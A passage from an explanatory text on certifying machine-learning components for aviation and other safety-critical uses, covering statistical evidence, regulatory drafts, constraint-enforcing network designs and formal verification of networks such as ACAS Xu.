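The team should also justify its numbers. If the network misread 1 approach in 100 in this light, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent approaches without an error, so 300 faultless approaches support the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100. With the condition present in 1 approach in 200, the contribution to the risk is at most 1 in 20,000, or half of the network's allowance. At the rainy airport with a west-facing runway, 1 approach in 10 meets the condition, so the same evidence would only limit the contribution to 1 in 1,000. The team would need 6,000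 faultless approaches to claim 1 in 20,000 there, and it may prefer to exclude that runway at sunset from the operating domain.

The label tolerance comes from geometry. If the camera's 60-degree field of view spans 4,000 pixels, one pixel covers about half a metre at a distance of 2 km, so a two-pixel error shifts the runway's labelled position by about a metre.

### Keeping the data sets apart

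Developers usually divide their data into a training set, which the algorithm learns from, a validation set, which they use to compare versions and settings, and a test set, which they save for the final measurement. (Safety engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that the requirements themselves are right, which causes some confusion in mixed teams.)

Splitting the video frames at random would invalidate the test, because the network would be tested on pictures almost identical to ones it was trained on. If 80% of the frames go into training, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours, each a tenth of a second away, is in the training set. Keeping all the frames from an approach in the same set removes this problem, but the network might still recognise a particular runway by the hangar beside it. An applicant who wants approval for runways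 in general therefore has to split the data by runway, while one who wants approval for twenty named runways can test on those same runways, provided that the days and the weather differ from those in the training data.

### Training and verifying the model

EASA initially accepts only supervised learning that takes place offline, before the component enters service. The FAA will likewise start with "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers must record the data, software and settings so that an auditor can trace any model version to the training run that produced it.

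Under EASA's guidance, developers need to qualify their training tools, or show that the tools are trustworthy, only if they want certification credit for the training process. EASA would rather they relied on the finished model, which stays fixed and which an assessor can test directly. That seems sensible, since a flawless training tool can still produce a bad network from bad data.

Model verification starts with performance on the independent test set, including difficult and abnormal conditions. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than it did in development. Statistical theory offers such limits, but the simplest ones are useless for neural networks. Suppose training could have produced any of *M* models, and the team has *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate on the training examples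 by no more than

√((ln *M* + 3) / 2*n*)

A modest network with a million 8-bit weights has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 100,000 approaches, the formula limits the excess to about 530 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A fresh test set gives a much tighter limit of 0.4 percentage points, because the team then has only one model to judge, so *M* = 1 and ln *M* = 0. That's still about 40 times the landing aid's allowance of 1 in 10,000, although a test with no errors supports a tighter claim. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a research project that the agency supported to recommend practical methods for objectives like this one.

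### Installing the model on the aircraft

Converting the model can change its behaviour. If the avionics processor stores weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 1/127, a weight of 0.0137 becomes 2/127, or about 0.0157, which is 15% too large. Most such rounding errors cancel out, but they may not cancel on pictures where the network was already close to a wrong answer.

Ordinary software tests won't find this problem, because the on-board code can multiply the rounded weights correctly and meet every requirement written for it. In discussing the draft aviation standard, Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers can judge whether the installed model is faithful to the trained one only after integrating it into the wider software or system. For the landing aid, the team would rerun the test approaches on the flight processor, compare the outputs with the laboratory results, and check that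 each frame takes less than a tenth of a second. If the team later changes the processor, it has to analyse which evidence still holds.

### A landing aid in flight

The FAA and Daedalean tried the W-shaped process on a landing aid in a joint research project completed in 2021. The system used a forward-facing camera and a neural network to guide small aircraft towards hard-surfaced runways, by day and in clear weather, and they flew it on real approaches. They wanted to know whether it could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails, and whether the process could support a future FAA policy.

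Flights like these can show that a design works in the air, with real vibration, light and timing, but they can't establish its reliability. Even after 100 approaches without an error, a team can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100 would fail, and the imaginary landing aid's allowed failure rate is 300 times lower. Flights in clear daylight also don't test the system in fog, where wrong guidance is most dangerous. Because this was research, it produced no approval that later applicants could cite. EASA's *Concept Paper*, its guidance for early applicants, includes the Daedalean system among its use cases, which EASA describes as partial applications of its guidelines.

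### The draft aviation standard

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is turning the process into a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, which is still a draft. When the two organizations presented it to the FAA in August 2025, they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and the target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026.

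The draft treats the models and the data processing they need as one unit, the machine learning constituent, because each can work correctly alone but fail when combined. For example, if the camera software delivers colours in the order blue, green, red and the network was trained on red, green, blue, both may pass their own tests, but the network in the landing aid will receive images with an orange sky. The existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware remain unchanged around this unit.

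The first issue will cover only supervised models that don't adapt in service, up to DAL C. It leaves out information security and human factors, and the committee has put off reinforcement learning until a second issue. A reinforcement learning agent creates its own training data by acting, so there is no finished data set to check before training. The requirements would have to cover the simulator and the reward instead. EUROCAE expects to publish an analysis of this gap in June 2027.

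The DAL C limit is a problem for the landing aid, whose undetected errors can be catastrophic. Aviation's system-level guidance can allow a lower level for one part when an independent part must also fail before anyone is hurt. The team could therefore conceivably pair a Level C network with a Level A monitor, but it would have to show that the two are independent. EASA initially accepts no learned components at Levels A or B, and it grants no reduction merely because the component is part of a larger system.

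According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the resulting component. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

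The FAA has a good case because training usually starts from random weights, so two teams can follow the same process with the same data and produce networks that behave differently. But measurements of the finished network are only as good as the test data, and an assessor can judge the test data only by knowing how the team collected, labelled and separated them. An applicant will need evidence about both the process and the finished network, and it would be unfortunate if the two authorities demanded it in incompatible forms.

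The draft is at least more detailed than most comparable guidelines. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing aviation, automotive and industrial guidelines with the committee's list of objectives, and only three covered more than half of it. Because the comparison used the committee's own list, the result partly measures how similar the other guidelines were to the draft.

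### Europe's proposed rules

EASA is writing binding rules at the same time, because the EU's AI Act requires it to. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that should eventually work across aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

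The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works alongside them (Level 2). EASA (2026) uses Level 3 for advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time. The landing aid would be Level 2, because the autopilot acts on the network's estimate while the crew supervise.

The guidance is changing faster than the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper, with consultation open until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (AI that reasons from explicitly written knowledge) (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unofficial summary, reports that the draft would also let some applicants lower the required assurance level by one step if their AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would be a real change, because certification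 has traditionally given no credit for accidents that a system prevents. The provision would also be easy to abuse, because a team has to predict the benefit before the system has flown.

### Cars, trains and medical devices

In December 2024, ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800, which gives carmakers guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, and it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its approach is similar to that of the landing aid's team. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI part, manage the data set through its own life cycle, and argue from the evidence that the result is acceptably safe.

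The rail industry is more cautious. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, write that it currently uses AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. They see no clear route to approval for other uses, even door control, which was SIL 3 on the Copenhagen metro. A recent German specification for rail, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, gives steps for defining and maintaining operating domains. But the Alstom team warns that maintenance takes time and money, because engineers may have to retrain the model and revise its operating domain when conditions drift away from the training data.

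The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such updates to medical devices in advance. With its application, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely effect on safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of a heart monitor might plan to retrain its model each year on recordings from new sensors, and to release the update only if the model still detects 95% of dangerous rhythms on a specified test. Extending the monitor from adults to infants would require a new application if the plan didn't cover it.

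Such a plan relies heavily on the test set. Suppose a manufacturer tries 20 retrained versions, all slightly too poor to release, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data for each one.

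## Choosing a model whose form already guarantees a property

Some models have a structure that rules out certain wrong outputs, whatever weights training produces. Designers have this guarantee before they collect any data, and it survives retraining. Testing can't provide it, because a team can test a network on thousands of inputs and still not know what it will output on the next one. Each such guarantee covers only one property, though, and many reduce accuracy. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes "inherently safe design" as one of two foundations for certifying deep learning, with error detection during operation as the other.

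### Limiting the output

The simplest guarantee comes from saturation, which replaces any output beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the landing aid may steer at most 1 degree away from the runway's direction, the line `min(max(angle, -1), 1)` enforces this for every possible picture. Engineers can verify that line by conventional methods without looking at the network. Saturation doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the right answer always lies within the limits. But the limit must apply to the quantity that causes harm. If the code limited each steering command to a 1-degree turn, ten commands in one second could turn the aircraft 10 degrees.

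Many limits tie several outputs together. Suppose two pumps share a 10 kW supply and a network asks for 8 kW and 6 kW. Projection replaces this request with the nearest allowed one. For a limit of the form *a*·*y* ≤ *b*, the nearest allowed point is

*y* − max(0, *a*·*y* − *b*) *a* / ‖*a*‖²

The request is 4 kW over the limit, so the formula takes 2 kW from each pump and leaves 6 kW and 4 kW.

Developers could instead penalise violations during training, but *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) notes that a penalty doesn't guarantee compliance. The paper describes HardNet, which uses a projection as the network's last layer, including during training. A large enough HardNet can still approximate the functions that obey the constraint to whatever accuracy its developers want. *Pinet* (Grontas and colleagues, 2025) projects onto any suitable convex set. A set is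 convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Pinet's limits can change with the situation, so the pumps could have a lower limit in hot weather.

Curved limits are harder to enforce because the nearest allowed point often has no convenient formula. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) moves the model's output towards the allowed set in repeated small corrections. Under certain regularity conditions, this method can meet the limit to any chosen tolerance. An engineer who needs a strict limit of 10 could therefore check that the conditions hold, then set the limit to 9.99 with a tolerance of 0.01.

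Projection can also make training harder. It maps a request for 9 kW and 7 kW to 6 kW and 4 kW, the same result as for the request for 8 kW and 6 kW, so training gets no signal that one request was worse than the other. In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) note that ordinary projection collapses forbidden outputs onto the boundary of the allowed set in this way, and they map outputs into its interior instead.

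Designers can also limit what a language model outputs. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates by probability. Suppose a port uses a language model to turn a crane driver's spoken requests into commands. The designers write a grammar that allows only `RAISE` or `LOWER`, followed by a whole number of metres from 1 to 5. Before each choice, the software sets the probability of every token the grammar forbids to zero and scales up the rest. Every completed output is then a valid command, so the crane never receives an order to lift by 50 metres.

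The command may still be wrong, and the grammar can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model assigns 70% probability to asking the driver to repeat the request, 20% to `RAISE` and 10% to `LOWER`. The grammar has no command for asking, so rescaling the other two probabilities gives 67% for `RAISE` and 33% for `LOWER`. `RAISE` becomes the likely output, although the model originally gave it only 20%. The designers could fix this by adding `REPEAT` to the grammar.

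### Monotone networks and lattices

In many engineering relations, the output never falls when a particular input rises. For example, a heavier aircraft needs at least as much runway as a lighter one in the same conditions. An ordinary network can fit the data well and still predict a shorter distance for a slightly heavier aircraft at weights between the training examples. A network built to be monotone in weight cannot produce this error for any input.

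The usual way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights and use activation functions that never decrease, so that raising an input can't lower the output. If the output should fall as an input rises, as landing distance does with headwind, designers reverse that input's sign. They can leave inputs whose effect has no known direction unconstrained. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists this partial monotonicity as a required property for surrogates, which are fast models that stand in for slower calculations.

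A network with non-negative weights and ReLU neurons can only curve upward, so it cannot represent an engine's thrust levelling off as the throttle opens. Designers used to avoid this limitation with neuron functions that flatten at both ends, but these are harder to train. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that making all the weights non-positive also avoids it. With an even number of layers, the sign reversals cancel, so the network's output still rises with its inputs. The reversals also alternate the side on which the ReLU goes flat, which lets the curve bend both ways. Four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function.

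A lattice can also guarantee monotonicity. It stores an output value at each point of a grid over the inputs and interpolates between these values. It is monotone if the stored values never decrease as an input increases. Engineers can read and check every value, but even a grid with two points per input needs about a million values for 20 inputs. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices.

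Sartor and colleagues tested their own monotone network against others, including deep lattice networks, on five data sets. When predicting cars' fuel economy, their network had a mean squared error of 7.3 and the deep lattice network had 13.3, or typical errors of 2.7 and 3.7 miles per gallon. Every method in the comparison guaranteed monotonicity, so these results show that the choice of design matters, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity. That loss may be small when the true relation is monotone, because the constraint then excludes only wrong models.

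A monotone network can still give wrong values. For example, a network that predicts 500 metres for every aircraft is monotone. But checking a monotone network takes much less computation, because its largest output over a whole box of inputs is at the box's top corner. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the same idea to whole systems, such as road networks in which more traffic now never means less traffic later. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659 by checking the boundaries of finitely many boxes in simulation. Their method assumes that the system is monotone, which engineers have to justify from the physics.

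### A guaranteed over-estimate for an aircraft

Aircraft makers would like to replace some large calculations with small neural networks that fit on an on-board computer. For a quantity such as braking distance, an underestimate is dangerous, while an overestimate is only inconvenient. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) presents a way to build a network that never underestimates a monotone calculation.

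They divide the input range into boxes. They calculate the true value at each box's top corner and train a monotone network to output at least that much at the bottom corner. They call these targets majoring points. For any input *x* in the box,

network(*x*) ≥ network(bottom) ≥ true(top) ≥ true(*x*)

The first and last steps hold because the network and the calculation are both monotone. The middle step depends on training, but the team can check it at every box and retrain the network if any check fails.

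The safety margin depends on the size of the boxes. Suppose an aircraft that touches down at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/6 metres to stop. The distance is 600 metres at 60 m/s and 817 metres at 70 m/s. With one box from 60 to 70 m/s, the network must predict at least 817 metres at 60 m/s, 217 more than needed. A box from 60 to 65 m/s reduces the excess to 104 metres, but halving the width of every box along each of six inputs multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

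Gauffriau and colleagues name braking distance as a possible application. For their test they used an aircraft simulation with six inputs, which they describe only as representing a complex physical phenomenon. They trained on 150,000 grid points and measured the error on separate random points:

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Test points over-estimated | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
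| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, with majoring points | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The guaranteed network's error was more than 90 times the ordinary network's, but only 2% higher than that of the network trained on raised values. Most of the error probably came from the coarse grid, since 150,000 points over six inputs allow only about seven values for each input. The targets alone were on average 263 above the true values at the same corners. The paper gives no unit for the output, though it calls the results acceptable for the application. The network stores only 17,088 numbers, about a tenth as many as the data set.

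Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) studied braking distance in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*. They add a fixed amount to a trained network's output and use statistical inequalities to bound the probability that the result is still too low. This guarantee is weaker than the monotone method's because it allows some under-estimates and depends on how the team sampled its data. Airbus slides describe a similar exercise for landing distance, with open data for the Cessna C172, so outsiders can repeat it.

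### Input-convex networks

Convexity limits some monotone networks, but it can also be useful. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In an input-convex network, the weights between neurons can't be negative, but the weights on the original inputs can have either sign. The neuron functions must be convex and never decrease, like the ReLU.

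Of the two small networks for the train's stopping position, the correct one computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ and is input-convex. The faulty one computes 4 − *h*₁ − *h*₂, and this design rule would have excluded it because of its negative weights. But the rule would still allow a network that put the mark at 6 metres instead of 5.

Convexity gives engineers two useful guarantees. First, the largest output over any box of inputs is always at a corner, so they can find an upper bound for a network with six inputs by checking 64 corners, though 20 inputs would require checking about a million. Second, every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a controller that searches for the lowest predicted fuel use will find the best settings according to the model. If actual fuel use has two separate minima, however, the model can't represent them, and its best settings may be far from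 the real ones.

### Capping how fast the output can change

The Lipschitz constant *L* of a network caps how much the output can change for a given change in the input:

‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

In a classifier, the cap leads directly to a guarantee of local robustness. The network gives each class a score, and the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If the input moves by a distance *d*, the list of scores moves by at most *Ld*. In the worst case, half of the effect lowers the winner and half raises the runner-up. Each then changes by *Ld*/√2, and the margin shrinks by √2 *Ld*. The answer therefore can't change within the radius

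*r* = margin / (√2 *L*)

Suppose *L* = 1, the score for "runway" is 0.90 and the score for "taxiway" is 0.56. The margin is 0.34, and the certified radius is 0.34/1.41, or about 0.24.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary network classified a small picture with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, the network's *L* must be above 100. A network with *L* = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

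*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that calculating *L* exactly for an existing network is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for large networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper bound, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is about a million. Designers therefore restrict every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins.

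The restriction costs a lot of accuracy on difficult images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best results so far:

| Test set | Certified radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training data | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
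| ImageNet, with a model trained for a larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly. Its error rate is almost three times that of the first guesses of EfficientNet, an ordinary and much smaller network from 2019.

The certified radii are also tiny compared with ordinary physical changes in a scene. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and darkening all of them by 5% of the brightness range moves the picture by 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. That's nearly 20 times the radius of 0.14, so a certificate of this size doesn't cover the dimming from a passing cloud. Glare or snow on a runway would move the picture much further.

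The guarantee is more useful for components with a few sensors. If a controller's valve command changes by at most 0.5 percentage points per degree Celsius, and the thermometer is accurate to within 2 degrees, thermometer error can move the command by at most 1 percentage point. Engineers can compare that figure directly with the hazard analysis.

Brau and colleagues describe two further problems. The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for other image networks. The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Researchers who formally verified one such program found exploitable flaws in an earlier implementation, which could certify predictions that small changes to the input could overturn. One common way of estimating *L* approaches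 the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates *L* and makes the certified radius too large.

### Models that people can read

A decision tree asks a series of questions about its inputs and gives an answer at the end of each path. A tree with four levels has at most 15 questions and 16 answers, and developers can convert it directly into code:

`if vibration > 7 and temperature > 90: shut_down()`

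The tree allows many of the checks that learned components usually rule out. A reviewer can question the threshold of 90 degrees, trace the rule to a requirement and delete a branch that has no justification. Structural coverage is also meaningful again. The reviewer can see exactly what the tree will do, though the tree can still be wrong.

Small trees are crude, however. Each question usually compares one input with one threshold, so a tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. Adding levels makes the steps finer but the tree harder to review. A tree with 15 levels can have 32,768 answers, too many for anyone to review carefully.

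An additive model is smoother. It draws one curve for each input and adds the results:

output = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃)

Reviewers can examine each curve separately and find limits on the output by adding the curves' limits to *b*. If *b* is 0 and the curves reach at most 3, 4 and 2, the output cannot exceed 9. The model misses interactions, such as vibration that is harmless in a cold bearing but dangerous in a hot one, unless developers add a term for that pair of inputs.

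For control tasks, developers can train a neural network by reinforcement learning and then extract a readable policy from it in the form of a decision tree. They record what the network does in many situations and fit the tree to the recordings. Then they run the tree in the simulator, because its small mistakes lead to situations that the network never encountered. They add the action the network would take in each of these situations to the data and fit the tree again. They can give more weight to situations where a wrong action does the most harm.

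A tree that copies the network's decisions 99% of the time and makes ten decisions a second still disagrees with the network about once every ten seconds. The network's test results therefore don't carry over, and the team needs to test and review the tree as a policy in its own right. But the network never has to go on the aircraft, so nobody has to certify it.

All these models need inputs that mean something to a person. A small decision tree over pixel values would be useless for finding a runway. Valentin proposes using a network to extract a few meaningful quantities from the picture, such as the aircraft's sideways offset and its angle to the runway, and a simple linear model to make the prediction from them. One of his tests checks that only one of the network's internal variables predicts each real quantity. That test provides evidence from data, so the model's form guarantees properties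 of the linear part only.

### Combining rules with a network

A symbolic system uses rules, logic or equations written by people. Engineers can trace how it reached a conclusion and sometimes prove that it follows its rules. A neuro-symbolic system uses a neural network for tasks that nobody can write rules for, such as recognising a runway, and uses rules for the rest.

In the landing aid, a network could mark the four corners of the runway, and conventional software could use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from them. That software has a real specification. It can also reject corners that no runway of the known length and width could produce from any position. This check would catch many mistakes, but it would miss one where the network marked a parallel taxiway of the same size. The geometry guarantees only that the calculated position is consistent with the corners, not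 that the network marked the right ones.

Physics can also set the bounds for a learned correction. Suppose engineers trust the *v*²/6 formula to within 10%, and a network adjusts it for tyre wear and runway texture. If they limit the correction to ±10%, the prediction at 70 m/s always lies between 735 and 898 metres. Bad training can make the correction useless, but it can't lead to a prediction of 300 metres.

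### When a bound is enough

The table matches each property to a hazard that could make it necessary. If no suitable form guarantees the property, the team has to prove that an ordinary trained network has it, or use a separate filter to correct the network's actions.

| Property needed | Technique | Example hazard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays within limits | Saturation or projection | Pumps overload their supply | Which allowed value is right |
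| Output is a valid command | Grammar-constrained output | A crane receives an impossible order | Whether it is the intended command |
| Output never falls as an input rises | Monotone network or lattice | A heavier aircraft gets a shorter predicted distance | The size of the output |
| Output is never below the true value | Monotone network with majoring points | An aircraft runs off the end of the runway | How large the excess is |
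| Small input changes have small effects | Lipschitz-bounded network | Sensor noise makes a valve jump | Large changes, and stable wrong answers |
| Highest output is at a corner, with no false minimum | Input-convex network | An unchecked setting exceeds a limit | Whether the real relation is convex |
| People can review every rule | Small tree, additive model or extracted policy | An unwanted function stays hidden | Whether the rules are right |
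| Known rules always apply | Neuro-symbolic system | A position contradicts the runway's geometry | Errors in what the network recognises |

The last column supports the serious objection that a bounded output can still be wrong within its bounds. Brau and colleagues raise it about their own subject, noting that if a classifier is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong for similar inputs. A landing aid could have several of these guarantees and still regularly line up with the taxiway instead of the runway.

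But a hazard analysis often doesn't require the model's answer to be right. In the test by Gauffriau and colleagues, the aircraft compares the network's output with a threshold to decide whether to act. With the over-estimating network, it acts less often, but only when acting is safe. Likewise, the chemical plant's optimiser could be wrong about the best temperature without choosing an unsafe one if its settings had hard-wired limits.

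Whether a bound is enough depends on the rest of the system, such as how quickly a monitor catches an error. Suppose the landing aid is wrong by its full 1 degree while the aircraft flies at 65 m/s. The aircraft then drifts sideways at about 1.1 m/s. If the monitor catches the error within 10 seconds, the aircraft is at most 11 metres off the centreline and still over a 45-metre-wide runway. After 20 seconds, it is about 23 metres off and no longer over the runway.

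The safe direction of error can also change. Over-estimating the landing distance is normally safe, because the crew choose a longer runway. But if the aircraft is short of fuel, the same over-estimate could lead the crew to reject the only runway within reach.

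## Proving properties of a trained network

When no suitable form guarantees a property, a team can train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it has the property. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Regulators already give certification credit for such proofs about conventional software. A trained network is in some ways easier to verify than a program, because its weights are fixed numbers and the whole network is one formula, but the length of that formula makes the proof difficult.

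### Stating a property and looking for an exception

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The network has the property if every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. For local robustness, the precondition covers all pictures within a small distance of a given one, and the postcondition requires the same label for all of them.

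A solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Finding one refutes the property, and engineers can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, the property is proved. A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it always reaches a correct verdict, given enough time. Sound but incomplete methods sometimes return "unknown".

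A function small enough to check by hand shows how the main methods work:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* from 0 to 2

Up to *x* = 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and *f*(*x*) = *x*. Beyond that, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, so the true range is 0 to 1. Suppose a team needs to prove that *f* never exceeds 1.

An exact solver considers the cases in which each ReLU is either on or off. The network is linear in each case, so standard methods can check it quickly. Here the first ReLU is always on, which leaves two cases. When the second ReLU is off, *x* is at most 1 and so is *f*. When it is on, *f* is exactly 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves the property.

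With 300 ReLUs there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns any logic puzzle of a notoriously hard kind into a small ReLU network whose output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such puzzles, and no such method is known.

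Their solver, Reluplex, is designed to avoid most of the cases. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. While searching for a counterexample, it allows values that don't match the ReLU function, then corrects the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. It also calculates limits on every variable, because a ReLU whose input must be positive is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that these limits settled the rest once the solver had split about 10% of the ReLUs.

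### Bounds that are quick, and bounds that are tight

Bound propagation calculates limits on the output layer by layer instead of searching. The simplest version uses intervals. For *x* from 0 to 2, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference, *f*(*x*), therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove that *f* stays at or below 1, because they allow the first ReLU to be 2 while the second is 0, which no single *x* can produce.

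Splitting the range at *x* = 1 helps only partly. On the left half, intervals give the correct range of 0 to 1. On the right half, the first ReLU lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so intervals still give a range of 0 to 2. The solver also has to subtract the linear terms, *x* and *x* − 1, before it puts in any numbers. The *x* then cancels, leaving exactly 1. Together, the two halves give the true range.

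Modern tools keep linear terms even for a ReLU that they haven't split. If its input *h* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, two straight lines enclose its output:

α*h* ≤ ReLU(*h*) ≤ *u*(*h* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

The tool can choose any slope α from 0 to 1 for the lower line. For the second ReLU, *h* = *x* − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line is *x*/2. With α = 1, the lower line is *x* − 1. Subtracting each line from *x* puts *f* between *x*/2 and 1, which gives the true range of 0 to 1 without any split. The choice of slope matters, because with α = 0 the upper bound on *f* goes back to 2.

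The bounding lines aren't always enough. If the range of *x* starts at −1 instead of 0, each ReLU can be on or off, and even the best slopes only prove that *f* lies between −1/3 and 4/3. Splitting the range at *x* = 0 fixes this, because *f* is 0 everywhere on the left and the right half is the case above.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure automatically. The tool calculates bounds, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits the input range or a ReLU and tries again on each part. Smaller parts have tighter bounds, but the number of parts can double with each level of splitting, so 20 levels can produce about a million. This approach dominates the field. Graphics processors can calculate bounds for thousands of parts at once, which an exact search like Reluplex's can't easily match.

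### Collision avoidance in 45 networks

Reluplex became well known for its application to ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions and advises them how to turn. The developers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together the networks take less than 3 MB.

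Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The lowest score wins. Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and checked each on the networks it applied to:

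| Situation | Required output | Result, by network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Same as 1, after any turn advisory | "Clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear" | 42 proved |
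| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left | "Clear" or weak left | Refuted |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right | Strong left | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left | "Clear" | Proved |

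Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total.

The refutations were at least as useful as the proofs, because they exposed faults in the requirements as well as the networks. The eighth property failed because one network's output did not match the table. Simulations had also suggested this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The second property failed on 35 networks because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the property.

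The proved properties cover less than their short descriptions suggest. The third property applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds. The proof does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet ahead. An assessor would need many more such properties, or one that covers the whole input range.

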